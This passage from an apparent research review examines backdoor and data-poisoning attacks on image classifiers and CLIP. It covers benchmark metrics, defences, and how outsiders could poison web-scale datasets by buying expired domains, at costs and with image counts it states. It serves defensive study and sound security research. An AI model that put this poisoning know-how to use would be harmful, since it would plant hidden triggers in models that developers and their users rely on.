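Of the 60 combinations of attack, network and dataset, 15 averaged above 99 percent success. Ten of those were on MNIST and none on ImageNet-1K. The results for AdvDoor and Narcissus probably reflect the settings as much as the attacks, since both depend on a pattern computed for the specific dataset. Narcissus cannot reach the lowest poisoning rate, 0.5 percent, on ImageNet-1K because each class is too small.

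Averaging attack success over poisoning rates again hides how much the result depends on the attacker's poisoning budget. BadNets averaged 99.3 percent on one CIFAR-100 network, so if the four rates are weighted equally, it must have succeeded at least 97 percent of the time at every rate. Blended's average of 51 percent on ResNet-18 could mean that it works about half the time at every rate, or that it succeeds at 5 and 20 percent but fails at 0.5 and 1 percent, the rates that matter to an outsider with a small budget.

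The clean-accuracy figures also have problems. On ImageNet-1K, the ResNet-18 trained without poison had an accuracy of 57.72 percent, while the averages with poison were between 63.77 and 65.15 percent. Poisoning is very unlikely to have raised accuracy by six or seven points, so something probably went wrong in the clean network's training.

BackdoorBench has a milder version of this problem in its ImageNet test. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, BadNets succeeded 75.86 percent of the time and Blended 98.59 percent, far more than at the same rate on the much smaller CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues describe a slight drop in clean accuracy, from 72.33 to about 69.2 percent, but they took the first figure from a public ranking instead of training a clean network themselves. The drop was almost identical for both attacks, which suggests that a difference in training caused it.

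### Visibility

None of the three numbers measures how easily a person could see the trigger. Only nine of the 183 papers in Abad and colleagues' review reported anything about stealth.

Wu and colleagues use several automatic measures to compare poisoned images with clean ones. The structural similarity index compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two versions of the same picture. The Fréchet inception distance compares a group of poisoned images with a group of clean images from the target class. Other measures rate the quality of one image on its own. Most attacks changed these scores only slightly. The Input-aware attack changed them more, because nothing in its design keeps the generated trigger faint.

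Such scores are a poor substitute for a human reviewer. The BadNets patch covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, so a measure that averages over the image may barely change, even though the white square is easy to see. The scores also ignore labels, so a truck with an invisible trigger would score very well on structural similarity but still look wrong among images labelled "aeroplane". A better test might show reviewers a mix of clean and poisoned images, with their labels, and count how many of the poisoned ones they find in a fixed time.

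### Detectability

Abad and colleagues point out that WaNet is hard to notice in the image but easy to detect in the network's internal values, which differ clearly between poisoned and clean images. Another attack, Adap-Blend, is easier to notice in the image but harder to detect in the internal values. If a paper reports only image similarity, WaNet would appear to be the stealthier of the two, which would be misleading if the defender never looks at the images.

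Networks often fit poisoned images faster than clean ones, because a trigger is easier to recognise than an object such as a truck. A defence called Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) therefore sets aside the 1 percent of training images whose error falls fastest, then trains the network to unlearn them.

In one case that Wu and colleagues describe, ABL set aside 500 images when tested against the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10. All 500 were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 10 percent, but none were when it was 5 percent, although 500 images picked at random would have included about 25 poisoned ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that heavier poisoning makes poisoned images easier to tell from clean ones. But in this attack, a rate of 10 percent also leaves no clean aeroplane images, so the example may exaggerate the effect of a higher rate alone.

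The networks sometimes learned BadNets's small patch more slowly than they learned the clean images, which made it a weak attack but also, at least in principle, harder to catch with this defence.

### Survival under defences

An attacker also needs the backdoor to survive whatever the victim does after training. A common precaution is fine-tuning, or training the finished network a little more on clean images. BackdoorBench fine-tunes on 5 percent of the training set.

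The 2024 edition summarises the effect of a defence in a single number, the defence effectiveness rate:

DER = ( max(0, fall in success rate) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1 ) / 2

Both falls are fractions between 0 and 1. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that lowers the attack success rate from 100 percent to zero without reducing clean accuracy scores 1. By this measure, most defences worked well against BadNets. Blended, which is just as old, remained effective against most of them on all four datasets.

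Like the area under a curve, the DER can hide a bad result. On ViT-B/16, fine-tuning lowered the success rate of BadNets from 94.11 to 8.81 percent but also lowered clean accuracy from 94.58 to 42.00 percent. The DER is 0.66, which is better than the score for doing nothing, even though the network is too inaccurate to be useful. ABL reduced the same network's clean accuracy to 10 percent, no better than guessing among ten classes, and would still score 0.55.

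Robust accuracy measures how often triggered images are classified correctly, which neither the DER nor the success rate does. After fine-tuning, it was only 38.60 percent for the ViT-B/16 network. The attacker could no longer choose the label, but most triggered images still got a wrong one. If the aim is only to have a stop sign misread as anything else, the attack still largely works.

Without a defence, attack success generally rose with the poisoning rate. After fine-tuning or any of three related defences, Wu and colleagues often saw it rise at first and then fall sharply. They suggest that a heavily poisoned network fits clean images less well, so further training on them changes it more. Their example is again the label-consistent attack, in which the network's accuracy on the fine-tuning images was 99 percent at a poisoning rate of 5 percent and 92 percent at 10 percent. The lower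 figure is roughly what one would expect if the network had stopped recognising most ordinary aeroplanes.

Wu and colleagues also found this rise and fall for BadNets, which is not a clean-label attack. It appeared on two networks, against a defence that combines fine-tuning with imitation of a cleaned copy of the network. On a third network, success kept rising. They repeated the PreAct-ResNet18 experiments with five seeds, and most of the curves kept their shape.

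Abad and colleagues report something similar on CIFAR-100. Under the same defence, the average attack success rate fell from 33.2 percent at a poisoning rate of 1 percent to 20.5 percent at 5 percent. But the average at 5 percent leaves out Narcissus, one of the hardest attacks to remove, because it can't poison more than 1 percent of CIFAR-100. Its absence alone could account for much of the fall.

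## What share of a training set an outsider can reach

Wu and colleagues could poison 10 percent of a training set because they controlled all of it. An outsider can only put images where a developer may collect them, so the poisoning rate depends on how much of the training set comes from places the outsider controls.

Schwarzschild and colleagues roughly estimated the share of a training set an outsider can reach when a developer builds it from an image search. They searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 images (for "frog") and 14 (for "dog"), with an average of 8.3. The five largest sources together supplied between 20 and 36.

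If a developer trained on exactly these 1,000 images, the owner of the largest dog source would control 14 percent of the dog images but only 1.4 percent of the training set. With more classes, the owner's share of the whole set would be smaller. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore consider 25 images in a class of 250 a large budget for a realistic attacker.

These figures show how much of a class an attacker who owns one source could control, but an attacker who posts pictures on many sites could reach more. The five largest dog sources, working together, would control 36 percent of the class. On the other hand, a "source" is presumably a website, and someone who uploads ten photographs to a large photo site controls only those ten. The first 100 results are also a small sample. A developer who wanted 5,000 images per class, as in CIFAR-10, would have to go much further down the list,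 where a few sites might supply a larger or smaller share of the images. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test how hard it is to get a new picture into the results.

### A backdoor that enters through captions

Some developers skip labelling images and train on whatever captions accompany them online. OpenAI trained CLIP this way on 400 million images. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. Training makes the two lists similar if the image and caption belong together.

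CLIP has no fixed list of classes. To use it as a classifier, a developer writes a description dᵢ of each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and chooses the class whose description best matches the image:

class(x) = the i that maximises ⟨ f(x), g(dᵢ) ⟩

Here f is the image network, g is the text network and the brackets measure how similar their outputs are. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes. If an attacker can make f's output for every triggered image close to g's output for "basketball", the classifier will label all of those images "basketball".

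Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested a backdoor attack on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images. They put a 16×16-pixel checkerboard, which covers about half a percent of a 224×224 image, on various pictures and paired each one with an existing caption that mentioned the target class. Using varied captions was important because with a single caption, the model could fit the poisoned pairs by changing how it represents that caption, without putting a backdoor in the image network. With many captions, it is easier for training to change how the model represents the checkerboard.

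With 300 poisoned images, or 0.01 percent, the attack success rate was about 50 percent. That is far below the conventional 99 percent, but about 500 times the rate expected from guessing among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower clean accuracy. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models for each poisoning rate and apparently counted the share that gave the target label. If so, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, and the success rate does not show how much the backdoor's reliability varied between models.

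Their abstract also gives a rate of 0.0001 percent, or three images, for an attack that uses no trigger and makes the model misclassify one particular picture. It succeeded 40 percent of the time.

Carlini and Terzis also kept the number of poisoned images fixed and changed the size of the training set. This tests dilution more directly than the experiment with an image generator did, though they measured it with a substitute for the attack success rate:

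z = (average similarity of two triggered images − average similarity of two clean images) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the similarity between clean images. In one model with 0.01 percent poison, triggered images had an average similarity of 0.78 and clean ones about 0.1, a difference of five standard deviations. With 300 poisoned images, the score stayed about the same from 50,000 training images to 3 million, while the poisoning rate fell from 0.6 to 0.01 percent. With 75, it held up to a million images and then fell at 2 and 3 million. Dilution therefore does matter eventually, at least for small poison counts.

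### Images that change after the dataset is published

Carlini and Terzis added the poisoned pairs to their own copy of the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* whether a real attacker could get such pairs into the training data.

Very large image datasets are expensive to store, and copyright and privacy rules make them hard to distribute. Maintainers of datasets such as LAION-400M therefore publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years later. The original lists did not guarantee that users would receive the images the maintainers had seen. Some domain registrations lapse in the meantime, and a new owner can put different pictures at the old addresses.

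Carlini and colleagues estimated how many images an attacker could replace by buying expired domains. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for no more than $60 a year. That is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. The table shows how much of six of the datasets an attacker could have controlled for $1,000. The shares are minimums, and the image counts are calculated from them.

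| Dataset | Images | Share on lapsed sites | Share available for $1,000 | Images available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual Captions | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| PubFig | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |

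For the ten datasets in the original study, the paper's text puts the share an outsider can reach for $1,000 at 0.02 to 0.79 percent, while its table gives 0.01 to 0.61 percent, perhaps because Carlini and colleagues updated only one of them. Both ranges exceed the poisoning rates in the published attacks that need the least poisoned data. For Conceptual Captions, the reachable share is 2,600 images, almost nine times the 300 that Carlini and Terzis used. On PubFig, Zeng and colleagues needed only 3 correctly labelled images, though an attacker would need all three to be listed under the same celebrity.

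The new owner of a website can change the picture but not the caption or name in the published list, so only images with a suitable caption are useful to an attacker. If the 41,000 images in LAION-400M were spread evenly over 1,000 subjects, there would be about 41 for each. An attacker who chose a common subject would have more.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether the fixed captions would defeat an attack. They replaced 1,000 images (0.00025 percent) in their own copy of LAION-400M, choosing ones that an attacker could have controlled for $1,000, and never published any poisoned images. The trained model gave a chosen picture the wrong label 60 percent of the time. They used ten target classes, so this rate may rest on as few as ten trials. The attack targeted individual pictures and used no trigger. The published evidence therefore shows that a backdoor can work in a set of 3 million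 images and that an outsider can reach images in a set of 400 million, but not that a backdoor can work in the larger set.

A replaced image harms only people who download the dataset afterwards. Carlini and colleagues monitored requests to a few lapsed sites they had bought, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1 percent of its images for less than $1,000, because some sites had lapsed during the nearly one year it took to collect the images.

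### What maintainers have changed

As a remedy, Carlini and colleagues propose publishing a cryptographic hash of every image, a short code that changes if even one pixel does. The user's software recomputes the hash after downloading and discards any image that doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets. By the paper's later version, six datasets had added hashes: Conceptual Captions, its 12-million-image successor, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION's larger collection. The researchers also added an optional check to the most popular download program, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests they recorded.

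Hashes only help users who turn on the check, and the check can also discard harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, perhaps often because a site had resized or compressed them. A strict check would discard all of these along with any poisoned images. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but Carlini and colleagues consider it too easy for an attacker to fool.

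Three datasets released after the paper first appeared, including Falcon RefinedWeb, still had no hashes when Carlini and colleagues updated their results. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, but most of the programs used to download those datasets did not check them.

Some datasets instead copy sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia, on a predictable schedule. A malicious edit that moderators soon remove may still end up in the copy. Carlini and colleagues suggest that maintainers copy pages in random order, or delay each copy's release until moderators have had time to correct it. This problem mainly affects text datasets, though some image datasets also list pictures from Wikipedia articles.

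### One percent of 400 million

The same poisoning rate is a very different task for an attacker on CIFAR-10 and at the scale of the web.

| Training images | 1% | 0.01% | 300 images as a poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (CIFAR-10) | 500 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 1.28 million (ImageNet-1K) | 12,800 | 128 | 0.023% |
| 3 million (Conceptual Captions) | 30,000 | 300 | 0.01% |
| 400 million (CLIP) | 4,000,000 | 40,000 | 0.000075% |

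A poisoning rate of 1 percent is modest on CIFAR-10, but on CLIP's training set it means 4 million images. Carlini and Terzis call even one million unrealistic, and designed their attack for someone who could poison between 100 and 10,000 images. The difficulty is getting the poisoned images into the dataset, since a computer could easily generate 4 million of them. Only 0.71 percent of LAION-400M was on lapsed sites, so an attacker who acquired all those sites would still fall short of 1 percent.

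Even a poisoning rate of 0.01 percent means 40,000 images in a training set of 400 million, 8,000 times as many as the five that Feng and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 at the same rate.

It is an open question how many images a backdoor would need in a training set of 400 million, but the dilution experiment allows a rough guess. If the number needed stayed constant as the set grew, 300 might be enough. If the attacker instead had to maintain a rate of 75 in a million, the lowest at which 75 images still worked well, the backdoor would need 30,000. Both numbers are below the 41,000 images that $60 would have bought, though it would be hard to reach 30,000 with suitable captions. The guess is rough because it extrapolates more than a hundredfold from a substitute score.

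### Four attackers and their budgets

The attackers in this literature differ in what they can reach, and so in which number constrains them.

| Attacker | Main limit | Most important measure | Budget that published evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious trainer | the customer's acceptance test | clean-accuracy cost | any rate, or no poisoned images at all |
| Data supplier | how much of the data it supplies, and how closely the buyer checks it | share of the target class | 5 to 20% of a class in Nguyen and colleagues' main tests |
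| Insider | how many images they can add unnoticed | poison count | from 5 copies of one photograph to about 50 images with a shared pattern |
| Web contributor | how many images a developer collects under suitable captions | poison count, then survival of filtering | 300 in 3 million for Carlini and Terzis, at about 50% success |

When the attack success rate is too low, a malicious trainer can add more poisoned images and a data supplier can choose better images, but a web contributor may have no other images with the right captions.

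The last column gives budgets at which attacks have worked in experiments, but a particular attacker may not be able to obtain them. The insider's figure of 50 images, for example, is based on Chen and colleagues' assumption about what one person could add unnoticed. The share a web contributor can reach is better documented, because Carlini and colleagues measured it on real datasets.

Many published backdoor attacks require control of a larger share of the training data than an outsider is likely to get. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared the assumptions in 32 backdoor papers with a survey of 271 people who work with AI. The attacks in twenty of the papers altered 10 to 30 percent of the training data, and those in the other twelve altered less than 10 percent. Of the survey respondents, 30.3 percent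 used no data from public sources and 20.4 percent drew less than a tenth of their data from them. Fewer than 10.7 percent drew 10 to 30 percent of their data from public sources, the range that most of the papers studied.

These shares are upper limits on the poisoning rate that one web contributor could reach, since nobody controls everything a company takes from public sources. The figures for image classifiers could be quite different, because the survey covered AI projects of all kinds and about a fifth of respondents skipped this question.

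### Why a low poisoning rate may be overvalued

Most of Grosse and colleagues' respondents, 71.6 percent, said that third parties had no access to their training data, and only 6.6 percent said that it was public. Just 4.7 percent allowed outsiders to reach both the training data and the inputs of the finished model, which an attacker needs in order to plant a backdoor and then use it. On these figures, an attack that needs only 0.01 percent of the data looks like a solution to a problem that few attackers will ever have. (Some of the inaccessible data still came from public sources, where someone could have altered it earlier.)

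In the same survey, 48.1 percent of respondents took a model from a third party and trained it further on their own data. The publisher of such a model can poison as much of the original training data as it likes, and a supplier that sells a small company a complete dataset may control whole classes. In both cases the victim should care more about whether the backdoor survives later training than about whether it took 50 images or 5,000 to create.

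Data cleaning may also remove poisoned images. People look at the images in a curated dataset, and labelling ImageNet cost an estimated several million dollars. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes poisoning as possibly difficult in such datasets but easy in the uncurated collections behind large image-text models. Those collections usually get only automatic cleaning, such as removing duplicates. Carlini and Terzis point out that this cleaning is meant to catch errors, not attackers, and that tiny changes to an image can defeat it. Their backdoor attack put the trigger on different pictures, so a search for identical images would probably have missed them even without such changes.

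Later training is a more serious obstacle. Carlini and Terzis also used their poisoned models only to extract features from images, and trained a simple classifier on the features of 50,000 clean ImageNet images. The trigger sometimes failed on this classifier even though it worked on the same model's zero-shot classifier. They did not find out why. A developer who adapts a model this way may therefore remove a backdoor without knowing it was there, though relying on this would be unwise.

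*CleanCLIP* (2023) proposes a way to reduce the effect of poisoned data on image-text models. Most of its attacks used 1,500 poisoned images from Conceptual Captions, five times as many as Carlini and Terzis needed for a success rate of about 50 percent. The experimenters had to assume that their copy of the dataset, downloaded in January 2022, was clean before they poisoned it.

The objection is convincing for a company that trains on its own photographs or buys its data from a single supplier. It is weaker for a company that downloads a large model, because whoever trained that model may have used hundreds of millions of unchecked images from the web. If an outsider poisoned some of those images, every team that later adapted the model could inherit the backdoor. A low poisoning rate therefore matters indirectly even to teams that never collect images from the web.

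Below a certain poisoning rate, further reductions hardly help some attackers. An attacker who can control 41,000 images for $60 saves little money by needing 30 images instead of 300. The same reduction would help an insider much more, because an insider has to hide every image from colleagues. It might also help a web contributor whose chosen subject has few suitable captions. A paper that reports an unusually low rate should therefore specify which of these attackers it assumes.

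### Official guidance and real incidents

Official advice treats very small poisoning rates as a real threat. NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks and defences, in March 2025. Vassilev, a co-author, states in slides on generative AI that poisoning about 0.001 percent of the data can cause failures and that large-scale poisoning is feasible. Carlini and colleagues give the same rate for some attacks on uncurated datasets. That rate equals 4,000 images in a set of 400 million but only half an image in CIFAR-10, so it makes sense only for very large datasets.

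The real attacks on image systems that NIST (2025) describes in its taxonomy's section on evasion altered the inputs to a trained model rather than its training data. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that verifies identities by face recognition, recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. In a later case, according to US prosecutors, a man used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Researchers who examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it, mostly by simple means such as cropping and blurring.

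To check whether anyone had already exploited the weakness in web datasets, Carlini and colleagues searched for sites that had changed both their owner and their images. In Conceptual Captions, they found one such site with more than ten images, and it was serving advertisements. They found none in copies of LAION-400M from April and August 2022. Grosse and colleagues mention an earlier survey that reported some cases of poisoning in practice, but they do not say that any involved an image classifier with a hidden trigger.

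None of these sources documents a malicious backdoor in an image classifier in real use. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because a successful backdoor leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged, so the victim may have no reason to look for it. The lack of documented cases also fits the incidents that NIST describes, since someone who can get past a face recognition check with a wig has little reason to poison the system's training data months in advance.
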